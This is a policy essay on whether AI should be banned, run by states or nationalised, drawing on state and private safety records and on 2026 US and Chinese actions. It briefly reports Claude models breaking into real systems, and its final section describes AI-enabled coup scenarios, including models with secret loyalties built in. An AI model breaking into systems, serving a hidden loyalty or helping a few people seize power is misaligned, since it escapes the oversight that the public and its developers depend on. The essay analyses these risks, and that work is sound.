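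How well anyone could enforce a treaty depends greatly on where it sets its limits. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten list, a draft from MIRI researchers would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, less than experts think GPT-4 needed in 2022. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 of them would pass that limit in about three days. *A Narrow Path*, a plan whose lead author founded ControlAI, sets its limit at 10²⁷, which the same site would need nearly eight years to reach.

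The higher limit is much easier to enforce by satellite, but it gives less protection if dangerous models come to need less compute. MIRI's draft would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Satellites could not find clusters that small, so the treaty would depend on counting chips and on whistleblowers.

A ban that covered states as well as companies would make violations easier for inspectors to identify, because any large undeclared cluster would break the rules, whatever its owner said it was for. If the ban covered only companies, a government could explain the same cluster as its own lawful research, and inspectors would have no violation to report. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar weakness because it allows work on germs for defence, so a government can present a suspicious laboratory as a vaccine facility.

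A ban on companies alone would let governments continue legally, so the fear that states would continue is a strong objection to it. The objection is weaker against a ban that binds states and gives inspectors real access, at least while frontier AI needs enormous data centres. A state might still cheat, but it would probably have to work with fewer chips and more slowly than companies do now. The greater difficulty is getting the United States and China to accept such a ban.

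### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Nothing that Britain, China or the United States announced in late 2026 came close to a ban on private development. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI does good and is kept from people who would misuse it.

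Burnham plans to seek an international agreement on AI regulation before passing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The announcement includes no limit on how capable a system may be and no rule for governments' own classified work. But the agreement could be a useful first step, because a stricter treaty would also need incident reports and independent experts.

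In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Roytburg points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

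The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That same week his government had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. This suggests that the American government, at least, wants the technology and distrusts China, as the argument about secret programmes assumes.

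Neither side has explained how the military promise would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It would also be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious effort, governments would have only a limited ability to verify rules about AI in weapons.

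## Do states run dangerous technology more safely than companies?

Moving AI development from companies to governments would reduce the chance of an accident only if governments did the work more carefully. There is no known state laboratory at the frontier of AI, so the best evidence comes from industries where public bodies and companies have run the same kind of plant.

### Power plants, hospitals and waterworks

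American clean air and drinking water laws bind towns and federal agencies as well as companies. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares how well public and private facilities obeyed these laws. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Public bodies owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. The comparison allows for differences in size, past violations, local incomes and the state where each facility operates.

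| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking the air law in a given year | 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent breach of the air law | 20% more likely |
| Breaking health rules for drinking water | 14% more violations |
| Failing to test water or report results properly | 29% more violations |
| Paying a fine after breaking the air law | 20% less likely |
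| Facing formal action after breaking the water law | 3% less likely (could be chance) |

The differences are modest in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the air law in a typical year, and public ownership raised that rate by roughly one percentage point. The largest gap was in testing and reporting. Konisky and Teodoro consider this the better guide to how well a utility is managed, because a utility may break a health limit just because it draws its water from a dirty river.

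They explain the gap by the different consequences public and private owners face for obeying or breaking the rules. A company that needs new equipment can usually pass the cost on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. Fines also work badly on public bodies, since the taxpayers who pay them are the people the regulator is protecting. A regulator can threaten to close a company, but that threat isn't realistic against a public body such as the US Navy. Public bodies also have powerful political allies. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that broke environmental law, Congress gave it an exemption.

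Public bodies may also serve places that no company wants, and the statistical adjustments only partly account for this. When the researchers included every large air polluter rather than only power plants and hospitals, they could no longer distinguish the gap from chance. An earlier study of water utilities, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think its detailed results agree with theirs. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky also warned against treating the findings as a simple case for privatisation, which can reduce accountability. But Konisky and Teodoro's study counts against assuming that an owner without shareholders will follow safety rules more closely.

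### Reactors before and after a sale

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers, which had to sell their electricity in a competitive market. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that utilities kept.

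Safety improved at the reactors that utilities sold. They had fewer malfunctions that forced a sudden change in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Safety improved even though output rose by about 10 percentage points, which meant more running time in which accidents could happen.

Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalyzed emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, and when they left out 2008 and 2009, they could not distinguish it from chance. Hausman published a reply. The improvement is in doubt, but neither study found that the sales made reactors less safe.

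Hausman's study doesn't compare the state with private companies, because many of the "public utilities" that sold reactors were privately owned. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) points out that the term refers to the service they provide, not to their owners. The sales changed how much an owner lost when a reactor stood idle. Regulators had set the old owners' prices to cover their costs, whereas the new owners kept whatever they earned. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run, each day of shutdown costs its new owner $480,000, which is a good reason to maintain it well.

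In a London School of Economics blog post, Hausman (2014) adds that this incentive depends on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. The incentive also weakens when a reactor is about to close permanently. The law limits what an owner must pay after a catastrophe, and nobody can measure directly how likely a catastrophe is. AI companies rarely face anything like a forced shutdown, though the Commerce Department's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 came close.

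Benson's figures from other countries also suggest that ownership isn't decisive. From 2009 to 2018, American reactors were available to run 92% of the time and France's state-run reactors only 73%. But a 1993 study had found French reactors, then also state-run, more reliable than American ones, and attributed this partly to a single national operator that could spread lessons between plants. Availability is only a rough guide to safety, since a cautious operator may shut down a reactor more often.

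### When the profit motive costs lives

Private equity firms buy businesses, often with borrowed money, and try to make them more profitable within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines what happened when such firms bought American nursing homes. The data cover 4.2 million short-stay patients and about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of these homes.

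The homes took in healthier patients after a sale, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The researchers instead used the fact that people tend to pick a home near where they live. Someone who lives close to a private equity home is more likely to end up in it, for reasons that have little to do with health. Using this method, they found that going to such a home raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the following 90 days by 11%, while the simple comparison had put the increase at 2%.

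Nursing assistants, who provide most of the care, spent 3% less time per patient after a sale, while the homes' interest payments more than tripled. Quality fell mainly in homes that relied more on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Patients found it hard to judge the care, and somebody else paid for much of it, so a home could provide worse care without losing business.

All these homes were run for profit before and after the sale, so the study compares a stronger profit motive with a weaker one. The reactor comparison was similar but had the opposite result. The results probably differ because a reactor owner loses money as soon as something goes wrong, whereas a nursing home can save money on care that few people can check. Frontier AI seems closer to the nursing home, because buyers can't inspect a model for safety and most of the people at risk aren't buyers.

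### Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The laboratory was part of the same weapons programme as Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, the former Biopreparat official, blamed workers who forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system, according to Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk*. Outside scientists could not confirm this, but Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) traced the spores to the laboratory in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They identified 66 people who had died and found that nearly all the victims whose locations they could determine had lived or worked in a strip about 4 kilometres long, directly downwind of the laboratory. Sheep died along the same line as far as 50 kilometres away.

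Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Police shot stray dogs, and uninspected meat was burned at checkpoints. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, though they might have saved more people if they had known. Tests identified anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release. At least 26 of the 66 people who died fell ill after that, according to the dates in Meselson and colleagues' list of cases. Health workers gave antibiotics to patients' families and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but many of those 26 might have survived if everyone downwind had been treated from the first day.

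The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. A 1991 note by a Soviet state adviser, held in the Meselson Archive, describes a secret letter from June 1979 in which the health minister told the head of the KGB that spores had come from the roof of a building. If the note is accurate, senior officials knew the truth within about two months and concealed it for 13 years.

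Secrecy hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk accident, but at Chernobyl it also contributed to the disaster. Operators slow a reactor by inserting control rods, but a design flaw in Chernobyl's reactors meant the rods could briefly speed up the reaction as they went in. Engineers measured this effect in December 1983 while starting up the plant's fourth reactor, according to Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*. Plans to improve the design moved slowly or came to nothing. On 26 April 1986, the operators of that reactor let it become unstable during a test. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods went in and the reactor exploded.

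The state had received other warnings. The KGB (1982) reported an accident at Chernobyl that September, which the authorities kept secret. The next year Samoilov (1983), a KGB colonel, wrote in *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* that Chernobyl and two other plants were extremely dangerous. Soviet planners had no shareholders, but some Western analysts suspected them of accepting a less safe fuel to keep running costs down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*.

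*Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) uses declassified documents to show that the Soviet leadership learned in early July 1986 that the reactor's design was partly to blame for the explosion. Within days the KGB had a list of facts about the accident to keep secret (KGB, 1986). In August, Soviet experts told the IAEA that operators' mistakes were the main cause. The agency's advisers shifted the emphasis to the design only six years later, in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which also criticised nuclear regulation throughout the Soviet Union. When the Soviet regulator finally planned its own inquiry, its chief warned that the work could have serious political consequences, the head of the inquiry told *Nuclear Engineering International*. A regulator has good reason to fear such consequences when it answers to the same leaders as the plant.

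### Hanford's secret releases

Democratic governments have also kept dangerous releases secret. The Hanford site in Washington state made plutonium for American nuclear weapons from 1944 to 1987. In December 1949 it deliberately released between 7,000 and 12,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment to help the military detect Soviet plutonium plants. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a privately owned reactor, released about 20 curies of radioactive iodine. People living downwind of Hanford learned of the experiment in 1986, when the Department of Energy published thousands of pages of records after pressure from local campaigners and journalists. A large study later found no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease, so it is unclear how much harm the iodine did.

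Hanford also left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have leaked or probably leaked. The cleanup will take decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Private business had a part in this, since du Pont and then General Electric ran Hanford under contract. But the government owned the site, decided how much plutonium it needed and protected the contractors from most liability. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both making the plutonium and supervising safety. Until a federal court ruled against it in 1984, the Department of Energy maintained that hazardous waste law did not apply to its weapons plants, an argument that a private chemical company could not have made.

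Sellafield, Britain's state-owned nuclear site, had similar problems. In 1992 a worker looking through a murky window happened to notice spilled plutonium, which could have started a chain reaction if it had lain differently. Staff often failed to tell their company's management what was going on, according to an account in The Independent.

### Deadlines at NASA

NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, and all seven astronauts on each died. The agency had no owners seeking profit, but it had told Congress that the shuttle would fly often and cheaply, and was aiming for 24 flights a year. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, and the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers, who had a valuable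 contract to protect, overruled their engineers.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official inquiry into the Challenger disaster, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Engineers had asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers turned them down. NASA was under pressure to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, and investigators concluded that the deadline had influenced its decisions. They also found that NASA's safety staff got their money and authority from the programme they were supposed to check, a problem similar to one identified 17 years earlier.

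NASA could not hide the Challenger and Columbia accidents, because millions of people saw them on television. The Challenger inquiry published its report, including the engineers' warnings, within about five months. This was far better than the Soviet response to Chernobyl in the same year, but it did not prevent the Columbia disaster, which had similar causes.

The US Navy has run nuclear reactors on ships for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident, while the Soviet navy had several reactor accidents that killed sailors. Both navies were state-run, so profit doesn't explain the difference.

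### Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon

Companies have caused disasters as bad as most of these. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and about 40 tonnes of poisonous gas escaped. The official death toll is more than 5,000, and some estimates exceed 15,000, far more than the immediate deaths at Chernobyl. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant. The plant was losing money, and its managers had cut staff and switched off the tank's refrigeration. Other safety equipment was also out of service. Union Carbide blames a saboteur, but sabotage wouldn't explain why so many of the safeguards weren't working.

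The plant's medical officer told local doctors that the gas was only an irritant. Fearing for its reputation, the company thus misled doctors much as the Soviet military had. But Union Carbide could not hide the accident itself, and in 1989 it settled with the Indian government for $470 million.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The oil company BP was about six weeks behind schedule on the well, and the rig cost it around $1 million a day. A presidential commission found that several risky decisions by BP and its contractors had saved time and money. The federal agency that inspected rigs also collected the government's income from offshore oil, so the government had a financial interest in drilling too. The agency had also let the industry influence its rules.

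BP has since paid more than $60 billion in fines, compensation and clean-up costs, a far larger penalty than any public body has faced. This gives other oil companies a reason to be careful. A shared reputation can also make companies more careful. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Wolak and Taylor partly credit the institute for the industry's good safety record, though it was backed by a government regulator with the power to close plants.

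### Which of these causes would a state AI project share?

A state AI project would have deadlines, and if it was racing a rival country, those deadlines might be harder to move than NASA's, because finishing the space station late carried no risk of losing a war. Officials who believed that China was a few months behind would have a stronger reason than NASA's managers had to overrule an engineer who wanted to wait.

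A state AI project would probably be more secretive than today's companies, because AI's military uses make it more like Hanford's plutonium than the space shuttle. Secrecy matters for safety because developers can learn from each other's mistakes. When Anthropic published its account of how Claude models had broken into real systems, other companies could check their own test environments for the same fault. A classified laboratory might not be allowed to share such a warning. The operators at Chernobyl were not properly warned about the reactor's control rods.

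State-run AI would also be harder to oversee. The American government could suspend Fable 5 within days because it didn't own the model. A regulator trying to stop a government model that the armed forces relied on would have to overrule its own president or defence ministry. Fines would be nearly useless against a state developer, as they are against a town's waterworks. That matters less for the worst accidents, because fines would also do little to deter a company that couldn't pay for the damage.

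A state project would escape some of the pressures on companies. It would not need to please investors or sell a model quickly to pay for the next one, and it could keep an unsafe model off the market without losing revenue. It might still cut costs to stay within its budget, and it would probably hire contractors that wanted to keep their contracts. It could also lobby. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which is government-owned, obtained its exemption from Congress.

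The statistical studies can't settle how large these effects would be for AI. They measure frequent, small failures in mature industries, where the law sets clear pollution limits and inspectors can measure whether they are met. Nobody has an equally good test of whether an advanced AI system is safe. The big disasters are too few and too different from one another to give an accident rate for states or companies.

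Counts of reported accidents are a poor guide to whether states or companies are safer, just as they are for ranking AI companies. Bizet (2017) found that monitoring by local groups led managers of French nuclear reactors to report incidents more faithfully, but not to take more care. A state AI laboratory might therefore appear safer than Anthropic or OpenAI simply because it reported fewer of its accidents.

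## Would government ownership or control of AI companies lower the risk?

There is no known state-run frontier laboratory to judge by, but in 2026 the American government exercised a good deal of control over AI companies without owning them. Its decisions give some idea of what it would do with more control.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the US military on condition that nobody used them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon wanted the limits removed. After months of talks failed, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The label stops the military and its contractors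 from using Claude. Officials typically give it to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Hegseth had used two laws, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the majority accepted that this could endanger military operations. It held that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals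 court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The dissenting judge wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

In this case the state clearly pushed towards use. The Pentagon has a serious argument, since an army can't depend on a tool that might refuse an order in the middle of an operation, and nobody elected Anthropic's managers to set military policy. But one of the two limits protected Americans from their own government. If the Pentagon had owned Anthropic, it could have ordered both limits removed, and no independent company could have taken it to court.

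### What the government wanted for itself and for others

In early June, news reports suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* adds that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency to help. The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects American government networks, is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a risk three months earlier. This was another case of the government pushing for AI to be used, although the NSA could also use what it learned to defend American networks.

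The government was more cautious about Fable 5, the version of the model Anthropic released to the public. When the Commerce Department ordered its suspension that month, officials believed somebody had found a way round its safeguards, though they gave no details. Amazon, which rents computers to Anthropic, had reportedly warned of the problem. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad restriction.

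Outsiders can't tell whether the suspension prevented any harm. The Cairo Review is more concerned that nobody had clear authority to make the decision, so intelligence agencies, White House officials and a cloud company seem to have improvised. It also warns that foreign customers who fear losing access without notice may switch to Chinese open-weight models, making misuse harder to control.

An executive order in June was a small step towards caution. Under a voluntary arrangement it created, developers can give the government 30 days' access to a new model before its release, but the order rejected any licensing requirement. President Biden's 2023 order went further, requiring developers to report the results of their safety tests, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some AI executives reportedly think early access is now compulsory in practice. Early access lets officials look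 for dangers, and it also shows them new abilities that the government might want to use.

The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, except for work by a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. The request was cautious in that fewer people would learn how to break the codes, but the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it would also gain from keeping the knowledge to itself.

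In these cases the government was much more cautious about other people's use of AI than about its own. A state owner with the same attitude would probably be quite good at keeping powerful models away from criminals, but it would do less to prevent loss of control and might make repression easier. This evidence covers only a few decisions by one administration, and some details come from unconfirmed reports.

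The Cairo Review describes them as early steps in a soft nationalisation that could have three stages. The government would first demand information about new models, then require its permission for some training runs and releases, and finally tie the companies into military and intelligence work. It would consider taking ownership only if all this failed or a crisis occurred. The process could speed up if a model had obviously dangerous abilities, officials discovered a major training run too late, the armed forces came to depend on AI, or China made a breakthrough. The most likely result is something like the defence industry, in which companies remain private but their staff need security clearances and the government gets priority in an emergency.

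### Shares in the companies

Trump also said in June that he wanted the government to acquire stakes in AI companies, so that the public could share in their profits. OpenAI later proposed giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion, according to a report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50% public stake in the large AI companies.

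A small shareholding would give the government little power over an AI company and a conflict of interest that could make it less cautious. If a long pause for safety work cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, a 5% stake would lose about $8.5 billion. A 50% stake with voting rights would let the government order the pause itself, but would lose about $85 billion. A responsible government might accept that loss, since it would also have to deal with any disaster. But the agency that inspected oil rigs before the Deepwater Horizon accident had a similar conflict of interest.

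Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, suspects that Trump is demanding a share of the companies in return for not attacking them. That is a hostile interpretation, but it raises a real problem. Companies may expect gentler regulation if they give the president something valuable and harsher treatment if they refuse.

### How China controls companies it doesn't own

China's government has many ways to influence a private AI company. Developers have to register their models with the state, and officials can carry out cybersecurity reviews, set rules on data, decide who gets public computing power and arrange partnerships with state-owned firms. The Communist Party has its own channels into companies, and the guidance funds add a financial tie. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that it gives Beijing less reason to seize a company than Washington might have.

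Seizing a Chinese AI company could be counterproductive. China's best laboratories depend on young engineers who could work elsewhere, on open exchange with foreign researchers and on the freedom to try unusual ideas. If officials took over DeepSeek and its best people left, the state would own a much less useful company. Beijing would probably consider a seizure only in an emergency, such as a war over Taiwan or an indispensable company's refusal to cooperate. Even then, it would probably start with stricter licences, more party involvement and guaranteed access to the models.

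This kind of control doesn't necessarily make AI safer. Much of it is meant to spread AI through the economy and limit politically sensitive material. A model could satisfy officials on both counts and still escape its developer's control. China's latest five-year plan mentions managing AI risks throughout a system's life, but the effect will depend on which risks officials take seriously.

The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved with China's arms industry, even though the state has more control over AI companies in China than in the United States. The Pentagon and American intelligence agencies, by contrast, openly use American models. The comparison may be misleading because China is more secretive about its armed forces, but private ownership has clearly not kept American AI companies out of military work.

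Each country's growing control over its AI companies also alarms the other. Chinese analysts have taken the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and the engineers at the NSA, as proof that American companies will have to serve the state. Many American analysts already regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised. Each government might therefore respond to soft nationalisation in the other country with more of it at home. An outright takeover would presumably cause greater alarm.

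### Seize them, rescue them or leave them alone

*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) proposes that the United States seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, points out that some of the companies' researchers think AI could kill everyone, including one at Anthropic who has put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. For Ackerman, the issue is whether a few rich owners or the public should control something so dangerous. The government would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct some private production for national defence.

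That law may be too weak for the purpose, because it mainly requires companies to complete government orders before any others. The government might order so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would come close to nationalisation, but lawyers disagree about whether the courts would allow it. The US Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without Congress's approval.

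Ackerman also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the American security state. But a seizure under a defence law would give the models to the president, who commands that state. Ackerman wants the American left to adopt the idea of seizure, so a different president might carry it out, but later presidents would inherit the models too.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose nationalizing the two companies only if investors abandon them. They doubt that either company can make lasting profits, because a new model loses its value within months and Chinese competitors give similar ones away. Under their plan, the government would turn the companies' research operations into national laboratories overseen by Congress. Local or regional bodies would run the data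 centres like water or electricity companies, with regulated prices. Researchers would earn civil-service pay and would have to leave if they wanted more.

Investors have not abandoned AI companies so far, and Anthropic's record stock-market listing came three months after the article appeared. Buying the companies while they are valuable would be very expensive. At its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI alone would cost more than four times the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages for research and development.

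Their plan could reduce dangerous work, which a change of owner alone would not do. They want the new laboratories to stop pursuing AGI, focus on useful products and limit training to what the public benefit justifies. But Congress would have to keep choosing those aims, and in 2024 one of its advisory commissions recommended a crash programme to build AGI. Google and Meta could also keep pursuing AGI using their large profits from other businesses, and they would probably hire many of the researchers who disliked government pay.

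Some countries already have public AI laboratories that don't compete with other developers. Schneier and Sanders give Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as examples. Swiss public institutions trained a model called Apertus on about 4,000 chips, a fiftieth of the number in xAI's Colossus in early 2025. A state can therefore build AI without racing for the frontier, but it might still race if it owned OpenAI. Public laboratories also add to the number of developers without removing any private ones.

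In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, Adam Thierer opposes every kind of state ownership, from small shareholdings to full nationalisation. Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that competing companies find out by trying many of them. A government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms and methods to support. In the 1930s, the senators who wanted to nationalise arms factories left aircraft in private hands for a similar reason. Thierer would address the dangers and unequal gains through general regulations and taxes.

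This is a good argument against expecting a state owner to produce better AI faster. It's less persuasive to people who think AI is advancing too fast to be safe, because they would welcome some of the slowness Thierer fears. His warning about free speech is harder for them to dismiss. A government that owned the models people use to look for information could influence the answers people get.

### Sharing a project with allies

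Another proposal is for the United States and its allies to build frontier AI together with their companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with private development and a purely national project. The table shows its ranking of the three on seven desirable properties, where 1 is best.

| Property | Private companies | One nation | US-led alliance |
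|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to misuse AI itself | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgements and are not based on measurements. In them, a national project does better than private companies on accidents and theft, but is more likely to frighten other countries and to give one government too much power. Someone could therefore think private companies less safe and still prefer them to a national project.

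Allies would help with the cost, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They also have things the United States needs, including Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch company that makes machines for them. Belfield thinks a project in such a strong position would have less reason to hurry. Its members would also have to explain their decisions to one another. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress and even the vice president. Afterwards, the United States denied the bomb to Britain and Canada, which had helped to build it.

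Under Belfield's plan, the American government would still make the final decisions after consulting its allies. An ally that objected could withdraw its money or its chips, but countries that rely on American troops for defence might not dare. Ranking the alliance as the most peaceful option also seems optimistic, because China might be just as frightened by a group of rich countries that controlled the chip supply and excluded it.

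Belfield considered full nationalisation very unlikely, partly because the American government had shown little interest in owning companies for decades. It has since taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, which weakens that argument, though a minority stake is much easier to acquire than a whole industry. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from Forethought, an organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, explores a wider collaboration between governments. Forethought's researchers describe most of the series as unfinished work that they don't plan to continue.

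### What a single American project would change

If the government merged OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the rest into one project, they would no longer race each other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds that most of the likely effects could either raise or lower the risk.

The clearest benefit of government control seems to be an end to domestic competition. A single project could pause without falling behind another American laboratory, so it would have less reason to weaken its promises as the companies did. But teams inside it might still compete for money and promotion, and regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them. A merger would also end some good effects of competition. Companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research partly to seem more responsible than their rivals.

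The effect on the race with China is much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American laboratories together used more than three times as much compute as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. A single project with all of that compute could work faster and perhaps build a large enough lead to slow down later.

Suppose the separate American companies would need 24 months to build superintelligence and China would need 36, giving the United States a 12-month lead. If merging the companies into one project cuts the American time to 16 months, the lead grows to 20 months, and the project could spend up to that long on safety without falling behind. But if China responds by merging its own laboratories and cuts its time to 24 months, the lead shrinks to 8 months, which leaves less time for safety than if neither country had merged.

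The merger might also slow American work, because large government projects tend to be bureaucratic and a smaller number of teams would try fewer ideas. China might try to sabotage the project or blockade Taiwan to cut off the project's chip supply. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop at the critical moment, even with a comfortable lead.

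Better security is another possible benefit. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company could reliably keep out organised cybercriminals or dishonest employees, let alone a foreign intelligence service. A single government project would give thieves fewer places to attack, and the government's own experts could protect it. If each of five laboratories had a 10% chance of losing its best model to thieves in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%, compared with 10% for a single project with the same protection.

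But the project would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder and start sooner. It might also have so many staff and buildings that it would be no easier to guard than several companies. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep models from criminals and small states than from China, which has the means and the motive to keep trying. It thinks the government could, in principle, protect several companies or require them to protect themselves, instead of merging them.

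### Who could stop the people in charge?

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have no equals in the West. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else might have to manage with much weaker ones. Companies that compete for customers, by contrast, have to offer something close to their best. Few outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. That would be a serious loss if the project was also reluctant to report its own accidents, as the record of other state bodies suggests it would be.

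Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how such power could destroy a democracy. People who seize power have always needed help from many others, including soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that protection. A president or the head of an AI project might openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obeyed only one person. Someone might also build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it worked normally until the person it served needed it. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than its opponents.

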